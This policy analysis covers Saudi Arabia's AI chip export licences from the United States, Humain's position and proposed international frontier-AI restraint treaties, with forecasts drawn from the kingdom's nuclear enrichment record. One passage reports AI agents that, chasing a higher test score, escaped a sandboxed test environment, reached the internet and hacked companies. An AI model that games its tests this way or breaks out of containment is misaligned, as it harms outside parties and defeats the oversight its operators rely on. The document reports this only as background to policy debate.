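Saudi Arabia has needed American permission to import advanced AI chips since 2023, because Washington feared that China would get the chips or access to them. Humain spent much of its first year trying to remove that fear. In October 2025 Amin said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips. "I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, goes further, writing that Humain pledged to divest from China.

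The two governments settled the matter the following month, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, which also produced the defence agreement. They signed a memorandum on AI and then, on 19 November, a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Prince Faisal and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the partnership a "historic step" in a joint statement, published in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*.

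Each side emphasised what it had gained. The Saudi communications ministry listed chips, data centres, joint research and knowledge transfer (Gad, 2025, *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership*). The White House said that the memorandum gave the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". Unnamed sources had told Bloomberg that, under the accord, Washington would look favourably on licence applications up to an agreed number of chips (The Japan Times, 2025). Even with that promise, each shipment still needed approval.

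The same day, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the first approval, which allowed Humain and its Emirati rival G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. *Buying a brain*, an article in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, gives a figure of nearly 18,000 for Humain. The department issues the licences, so its figure is the better guide to what Humain may buy, but it doesn't show how many chips the company has received.

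The approval depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the requirements, but said it was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". A Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore said that the wider agreements contained terms against diverting technology to American adversaries, but that the specific conditions on the chips remained undisclosed. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) argued for making those conditions public.

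This secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude. The requirements could mean little more than guards, locks and a quarterly list of customers, or they could give American officials a detailed view of who trains what on every chip. The second would be quite intrusive inspection, so it matters a good deal whether Saudi Arabia has accepted it.

### The Emirates got easier terms

In July 2026 the United States relaxed its export controls for the United Arab Emirates but not for Saudi Arabia. The Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced AI chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). G42's exemption lasts only until 2027 unless its ownership changes, and Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of the company.

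Analysts disagree about what Washington received in return. Leber and colleagues found no new security commitments and no visible concession on Emirati ties with China or Russia. They also point out that the earlier limits on Chinese remote access lapsed with the export licences that imposed them. Dent calls the change a controlled upgrade, and cites Emirati assurances about protecting American technology, a public commitment to the United States as main technology partner, and investments there. The two accounts are compatible if the Emirates gave political assurances that nobody can enforce. On enforceability, Leber and colleagues have the stronger argument, because assurances of loyalty cannot be checked the way licence conditions can.

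Saudi Arabia would like the same treatment. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a "G42-style arrangement with Washington". If he is right, Riyadh may be willing to let foreigners own part of its national AI company in return for easier access to chips. Dent recommends offering the kingdom a similar arrangement in phases, with monitoring of chip use and enforceable limits on Chinese access. She also wants Washington to handle AI together with arms sales, nuclear cooperation and the rest of the relationship.

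### The American rule of November 2026

A company in China can use a chip without importing it by renting one in another country over the internet. On 19 November 2026 the United States brought in a rule against this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose parent company is based there.

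According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has a rating of about 15,800, so reaching the threshold would take roughly 760 of them, or far fewer of the newer chips that Humain is buying. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several sites.

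The rule also covers chips that are already in place. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips needs a licence. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

The rule restores earlier licence requirements for several existing groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster. Saudi Arabia has long belonged to one of them, D:4, which covers countries that raise American concerns about missile technology. Humain would therefore still need licences for its own chips, whoever its customers are, even though Saudi Arabia is not among the five countries that the rule singles out for a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil).

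For the kingdom, the main effect is to make it harder to do business with both superpowers. The Saudi telecoms company Mobily has partnered with BytePlus, part of the Chinese group ByteDance, to build cloud infrastructure. If that infrastructure uses advanced American chips and supplies enough computing power to ByteDance, it will need a licence. Humain's work with MiniMax is less clearly affected. Training a model for Humain on Humain's own chips might count as supplying computing power to MiniMax. Running the finished model for Saudi customers probably would not, because MiniMax would not be using the chips.

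The United States could penalise governments too. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in its export system. A country hoping for an upgrade like the Emirati one has good reason to enforce the rule at home.

### What Riyadh accepted and what it kept

Humain accepted most of what the United States is known to have asked for: licences, security measures, reports, continuing American monitoring and a ban on Huawei equipment. There is no public sign that Saudi Arabia rejected any security conditions on chips, although months of private negotiation may have softened some of them.

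Saudi Arabia kept the freedom to work with China in other ways. In the same week as the American deals that Dent lists, Saudi companies announced agreements with BytePlus, Tencent's cloud business and the computer maker Lenovo. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) described humain-m3 as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships. The model is consistent with Amin's promise about Huawei, which concerned equipment. It is hard to reconcile with a general pledge to divest from China, so either the American Security Project overstated the pledge or Humain interprets it narrowly.

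Washington also dropped one set of restrictions before Humain received any chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026. Saudi Arabia benefited, but so did many other countries, and American chip companies had lobbied hard against the rule. The licence requirement for chip exports to Saudi Arabia remains in force.

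### Sovereignty and international rules

Saudi organisations often talk about "sovereign AI" but define it loosely. Humain used the term to describe ALLaM as a model built in the kingdom and fluent in Islamic culture. In August, the French developer Mistral (2026) used it for a collaboration with Humain. Dent describes a practical version in which the kingdom keeps sensitive data under local control, owns its Arabic models and avoids depending on any one foreign company. This does not require a Saudi frontier model, but it does require that no outside power can switch the systems off. Humain cannot be sure of that while it depends on American licences for new chips.

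Saudi Arabia endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI summit in November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. Saudi Arabia also belongs to UNESCO, whose members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and to the UN General Assembly, which passed a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus in March 2024. None of these texts is binding or limits how powerful a model a country may train.

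None of those texts addresses giving up frontier AI, and neither do the Saudi announcements about Humain or the partnership with Washington, so they are not evidence that Riyadh would refuse an AI restraint agreement. But the Saudi government will find it harder to argue that the danger is imaginary after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration.

The two governments announced both the AI partnership and the end of the nuclear talks at the White House summit in November 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia and US seal major AI and civil nuclear agreements*, 2025). Saudi Arabia had refused both a ban on enrichment and the Additional Protocol in the nuclear talks, but it accepted American licences and monitoring for American AI chips. No published term of the AI partnership required it to renounce anything it might build itself.

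## Would Saudi Arabia agree to give up frontier AI?

Saudi Arabia would probably join a limit on frontier AI that also bound the United States and China, but would probably refuse a permanent ban that applied only to countries that are behind in AI. No government is known to have asked it to accept either. No published source appears to use the enrichment talks to predict its answer, so the predictions in this section are inferences from how it has handled enrichment and chips.

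### What an AI restraint agreement could ask for

Calls to slow AI development grew in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Later that month, employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field, which do not yet exist.

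In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and favored seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of this would restrict Saudi Arabia much, because it has no frontier developer to slow down.

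Other proposals would cost it more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations involved, known as FLOP, and has these main terms:

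- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The limit for further training of an existing model is 10²³.
- Training above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.
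- Members may buy AI chips under monitoring. Sales to other countries face a presumption of denial.
- A council that begins with the United States and China runs the agreement, and each of them has a veto.

The draft also restricts research that would make powerful models much cheaper to train. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that a member could leave on twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such safeguard to stop a country that leaves from keeping its enrichment plant. Members could also impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks.

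These limits would affect Saudi Arabia's existing AI work as well as any future frontier model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. By that rule, a new model with 34 billion parameters, the size of Humain's ALLaM, would reach the threshold for the ban at about 4.9 trillion tokens. To make the much larger humain-m3, its developer took a Chinese model and trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. If that training used all 428 billion parameters for every token, it took at least 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 26 times the limit for existing models. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but using 17 billion would be enough to reach the limit. Riyadh would therefore have good reason to ask for an exemption for Arabic models. The draft allows exemptions for work that its technical body considers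 safe, but Washington or Beijing could veto them.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a milder agreement, in which members would regulate frontier AI instead of banning it, share the benefits, and keep chips and large-scale cloud computing from countries that stay out. The benefits could include cheap access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power or cash. O'Keefe warns that the benefits must be useful to the recipient without letting it leave the agreement with assets such as chips and model weights.

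Other researchers see sharing benefits as a way to attract countries that are behind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal to certify countries that meet common standards and restrict their trade in AI products with countries that don't. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that past security agreements often used benefits to persuade countries to join or stay. Section 123 offers a similar bargain, and Saudi Arabia eventually accepted its conditions.

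### Who would be bound, and by what

A universal limit would set the same ceiling on training for every member, including the United States and China. MIRI's draft is the clearest example, although its council would not treat members equally.

Under a discriminatory ban, the leading countries would continue frontier training and ask the rest to renounce it. This would be the closest equivalent of the gold standard, which the United States asked of Saudi Arabia while enriching uranium itself. None of the proposals above contains such a ban, but a leading country might well prefer one because that country would give up nothing.

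Limits on hosted computing would restrict the data centres in a country, whoever uses them. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, recommended that the United States partner with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates on data centres, with safeguards so that neither overtook it in computing. This would be an unequal limit on hosting, because it would apply to those two countries and not to the United States.

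The length of a limit matters too. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, after which a new organisation would decide when development could safely resume. Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke argues that governments change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, and that a country with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat.

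### Four readings of the refusal to give up enrichment

The enrichment record supports at least four explanations of what Riyadh wanted, and they lead to different predictions about AI.

Saudi Arabia may have insisted on enrichment because it wanted equal status. The United States asked it to accept less enrichment than Iran had or the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed. In 2008 the Saudi foreign minister said that such obligations belonged in multilateral agreements. A government with these views could accept a limit that applied to every country but would reject one aimed at countries like itself. It might also object to American and Chinese inspectors approving its training runs, and ask for a seat on the council, which could add members under the MIRI draft.

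The main evidence against this reading is that Saudi Arabia joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which favours the five nuclear-weapon states. Riyadh has therefore accepted an unequal agreement before, at least when nearly every other government faced the same restrictions.

A second possibility is that Saudi Arabia refused in order to get concessions for agreeing. Saudi officials did make recognition of Israel something Washington would offer concessions for, and they were flexible about what form those took. If so, Riyadh would sign either kind of ban in return for large enough concessions, but would wait until the other members badly needed its signature.

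The members of an agreement to limit frontier AI might need Saudi Arabia to join more than its lack of frontier models suggests. In one of Finke's scenarios, a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre, and the members then consider leaving. Saudi Arabia has the money, land and energy to be that country, though so far it lacks the chips.

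If Saudi Arabia insisted on enrichment as insurance against a rival, its willingness to give up frontier AI would depend on what the rival did. Saudi leaders have said they would match an Iranian bomb, and in June 2026 their foreign minister stressed verification over promises. A universal limit could appeal to such a government because it would hold back rivals that are ahead. But the government would want strong inspections of those rivals and a quick way out, so it would much prefer Finke's four months to MIRI's twelve.

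The last reading is that Saudi Arabia wants enrichment as an industry, as its ministers say. This explains Saudi conduct least well, because an enrichment plant there would have poor economics, but it may best predict Saudi AI policy. Humain earns money from data centres and applications, so it would lose fairly little by giving up frontier training but a great deal if an agreement limited its data centres.

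| What Riyadh wanted | Universal limit on training | Ban only for countries behind | Limit on hosted computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal status | Accept, and ask for a say in running it | Refuse | Accept only if others have the same limit |
| Leverage | Accept late, for a price | Accept for a very high price | Accept for a price |
| Insurance against a rival | Accept if inspections of rivals work | Refuse unless the rival is bound too | Resist, to keep the chips |
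| Industry | Accept | Accept if data centres can grow | Resist strongly |

Outsiders would learn little about Saudi motives by proposing a universal limit, since Saudi Arabia could accept one in some form under all four readings in the table. Its response to a ban only for countries that are behind in AI, with generous payment and no limit on data centres, would show whether the government cares more about status or money.

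### Does the comparison with enrichment hold?

In the nuclear talks, Saudi officials could cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No treaty gives countries a right to train AI models, so Riyadh would lose its best legal argument in AI talks. But it has made no binding promise on AI like its 1988 promise on nuclear weapons. Negotiators would have to agree on both what is dangerous and what every country may keep. The preamble to MIRI's draft refers to preserving access to the benefits of AI, and Saudi diplomats would probably try to turn that phrase into a firm right.

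AI chips also have fewer suppliers than reactors. Saudi Arabia had four foreign bidders for its reactors, so it could wait. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. A coalition that controlled those companies could keep Saudi Arabia from building frontier models. China is developing its own chips, but it would be part of a universal agreement, and Humain has promised not to buy from Huawei.

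The shortage of chip suppliers is the best reason to expect more Saudi flexibility on AI, but it is easy to overstate. Riyadh had no known supplier of an enrichment plant either, and it still refused to renounce enrichment. A shortage of suppliers limits what a country can build without necessarily making it give up the right to build. It gives Washington more leverage over AI than over enrichment because the chips that could train a frontier model are also the ones Humain needs for its ordinary business. Saudi Arabia might therefore lose an existing industry by refusing an AI agreement, a risk it did not face when it refused the gold standard.

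Some in Washington already want to use that leverage. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2025 for using chips "as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". But American companies want to sell the chips, and the United States gave up its demand on enrichment partly to sell reactors.

AI is a much better business for Saudi Arabia than enrichment. The Middle East Institute (2026) describes AI as the Gulf states' hedge against falling oil income and a possible new basis for their power. Saudi Arabia can profit from AI without training a frontier model, though. Under the MIRI draft, Humain could keep renting out computing power for existing models and could in principle add more capacity. But the council could cap the world's annual production of AI chips, allowing only "modest expansion for approved applications". Humain plans to grow from about 100 megawatts of approved chips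 to more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, so such a cap would hurt it far more than the ban on training.

A refusal to limit AI would also be harder to interpret. Enrichment made so little commercial sense that Riyadh's insistence on it pointed to other motives, but money alone could explain a refusal to limit its data centres.

In the nuclear talks, Saudi Arabia's main worry about a rival was Iran, which Saudi leaders feared would attack. In AI, its closest competitor is the United Arab Emirates, which already gets easier access to American chips. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) recommends that the Gulf states, led by these two, first build national capacity quickly and then link it across the region. The two compete mostly for customers and prestige, which gives Riyadh less reason to keep a dangerous option open than fear of an Iranian bomb does. Israel is a more serious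 concern because it could use better AI in a war. Riyadh would probably want the Emirates and Israel bound by the same terms. It might ask for a clause, modelled on the Emirates' nuclear agreement, guaranteeing that no neighbour gets a better deal.

Large AI data centres are easier to find than centrifuges. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalent chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find a site with 1,000 chips, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

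Inspectors must find the chips and also know how their owner is using them. Suppose Humain had all 35,000 Nvidia chips that the United States has approved. Even if each were only as fast as an H100 and ran at half its rated speed, they could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 16 hours. A country that expelled inspectors could therefore break the limit within a day, though training a frontier model would take far longer.

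Saudi Arabia agreed to extra nuclear inspection at covered sites, and Humain accepted American security and reporting requirements for its chips. An agreement to monitor declared data centres would impose fairly similar terms. But Saudi Arabia has refused the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors seek access to undeclared sites. The MIRI draft would have inspectors help look for undeclared chips, and would rely on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Saudi Arabia would probably resist those terms more than it would resist the ceiling on training.

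Delay also does more harm in AI than in nuclear power. Saudi Arabia could spend fourteen years negotiating over enrichment because it did not urgently need reactors, but a data-centre company that goes without new chips for two years falls far behind. On the other hand, governments frightened enough to sign an AI restraint agreement would be in a hurry, and a country that can hold out for even a few months might get favourable terms.

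### How much should one refusal change the estimate?

The nuclear refusal is only weak evidence about whether Saudi Arabia would accept limits on AI, as a simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose Saudi Arabia either would refuse any limit on an important technology or is open to bargaining, and someone considers the two equally likely before looking at the nuclear talks.

Now suppose that countries of the first type reject the gold standard 95 percent of the time. Countries open to bargaining also reject it often, say 80 percent of the time, because it is one-sided and they can hope for better terms. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a country which rejected the gold standard would refuse any limit:

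(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 54 percent

The refusal raises the estimate by only four points, because both types usually refuse. The first type accepts 5 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, so acceptance would have cut the estimate from 50 to 20 percent.

The result depends on how often a country open to bargaining would refuse. Four of the six governments compared earlier, or about 67 percent, did not sign a binding ban. Using 67 percent instead of 80 percent raises the result to 59 percent, and using 50 percent raises it to about 66 percent. None of these results would justify much confidence that Riyadh would refuse every AI agreement.

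Saudi Arabia has refused repeatedly since 2012, but the later refusals add much less evidence than the first. The refusals were not independent, since the same government was repeating the same position to an American side that kept softening its demand. Five independent refusals would raise the original estimate to about 70 percent, so these should raise it by less.

Saudi Arabia has accepted licences and monitoring to get American chips, which suggests it may be open to bargaining over AI. If 60 percent of countries that would refuse any limit would still accept those terms, compared with 90 percent of countries open to bargaining, this evidence lowers the estimated chance that Saudi Arabia would refuse any limit from 54 percent to about 44 percent. The exact figure depends on these assumed rates, but a modest amount of evidence about AI itself can outweigh the nuclear refusal.

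### When would an agreement be worth signing?

A second illustrative calculation, in arbitrary units, compares a universal limit with a ban only for countries that are behind. Saudi Arabia should sign if the benefits it could get only by signing exceed the value of the option it would keep by refusing plus the harm of being treated unequally.

| | Universal limit | Ban only for countries behind |
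|---|---|---|
| Chips, models and other benefits | 25 | 25 |
| Gain from restraint by others | 20 | 5 |
| **Total benefit** | **45** | **30** |
| Option kept by refusing | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of unequal treatment | 5 | 25 |
| **Total cost** | **35** | **55** |
| Result | Sign, by 10 | Refuse, by 25 |

Saudi Arabia would gain more from other countries' restraint under a universal limit, because that limit would also stop the leaders. Forethought, a research group, imagines a future in which American companies build superintelligence and the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output. Forethought is writing mainly about liberal democracies such as Britain and Japan, but Saudi Arabia would have the same reason to fear being left behind. A universal limit would prevent that and reduce any risk to Saudis from a system that escaped human control. A ban only on countries behind the leaders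 would do neither, although it would restrain the Emirates.

Riyadh would still lose something from unequal treatment under a universal limit, because Washington and Beijing would run the council. Riyadh would stop accepting the limit if the option were worth more than 40. That could happen if Saudi leaders came to believe they could build frontier AI themselves, or decided they needed it to survive.

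The other countries could make the discriminatory ban acceptable by doubling the package of chips and models from 25 to 50, or by making the ban temporary. If a fixed term halved both the value of the option and the cost of unequal treatment, the total cost would fall to 27.5, just below the benefit of 30. The nuclear talks offer some evidence that Saudi Arabia might accept a temporary ban. The 2026 nuclear agreement postpones enrichment for at least two years, and Riyadh may have accepted a ten-year wait in a secret side letter.

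The same formula may explain why the gold standard failed. Companies from four other countries were offering reactors too, so signing with the United States would have gained Saudi Arabia little that it couldn't get elsewhere. It would then have refused even if it placed only a little value on the option to enrich and only slightly disliked unequal treatment.

Promised benefits are worth less if the supplier might withdraw them. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls. If Saudi leaders saw a one-in-three chance of losing the package, its value would fall from 25 to about 17, and signing the universal limit would leave Saudi Arabia better off by only 2. Chips already in Saudi data centres would be a more dependable benefit than access to American models, but O'Keefe does not want a departing country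 to keep that kind of asset.

### Conditional forecasts

No source makes these forecasts. The percentages are rough judgements based on the record and do not come from the illustrative calculations.

If the United States and China signed a universal limit on training and let members keep buying chips, there is about a 75 percent chance that Saudi Arabia would join within two years. It would first bargain over Arabic models, its data centres and a role in running the agreement. A serious reason for doubt is that Riyadh refused to make a binding promise not to enrich uranium even though it had no enrichment plant, so it may dislike giving up future options whatever the terms. But unlike the training limit, that promise would have left other countries free to enrich, and refusing it did not threaten the supply of anything Saudi Arabia already used. If the agreement included a right to search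 anywhere in the kingdom, the chance of Saudi Arabia joining would fall to perhaps 55 percent.

If Washington asked Saudi Arabia to renounce frontier training publicly and permanently while American companies continued it, the chance that Riyadh would agree would be about 10 percent. The best reason to think this is too low is that Humain depends on American chips. The United States could stop the supply, which it could never do with Saudi uranium. But it could also get much of what it wanted without a public promise, by making a training limit a condition of a chip licence. Riyadh might well accept that, especially if the Emirates did too, because the terms would be private and easier to change. The chance of acceptance would then be around 50 percent.

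There is about an 80 percent chance that Saudi Arabia would agree to monitoring of its large data centres if other countries' centres were monitored in the same way. The chance that it would accept a cap well below Humain's 2030 target is perhaps 25 percent, unless it received generous compensation. Riyadh's consent might hardly matter, however, because Americans control the supply of chips and will use much of the capacity, so Washington could enforce a cap through licences alone. Saudi Arabia would then be complying with a limit it hadn't agreed to, and would have more reason to look for Chinese chips.

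If the Emirates or Israel stayed outside a universal agreement, the chance of Saudi Arabia joining within two years would fall from 75 to about 50 percent. A strong argument against so large a drop is that Saudi Arabia joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed outside it. An Emirati refusal might therefore matter more than an Israeli one. If members could still sell chips to the Emirates, Humain would have to compete with Emirati companies for the same customers under stricter rules. If members cut off those sales, as the MIRI draft proposes, staying out would hurt the Emirates and give Saudi Arabia a commercial reason to join first.
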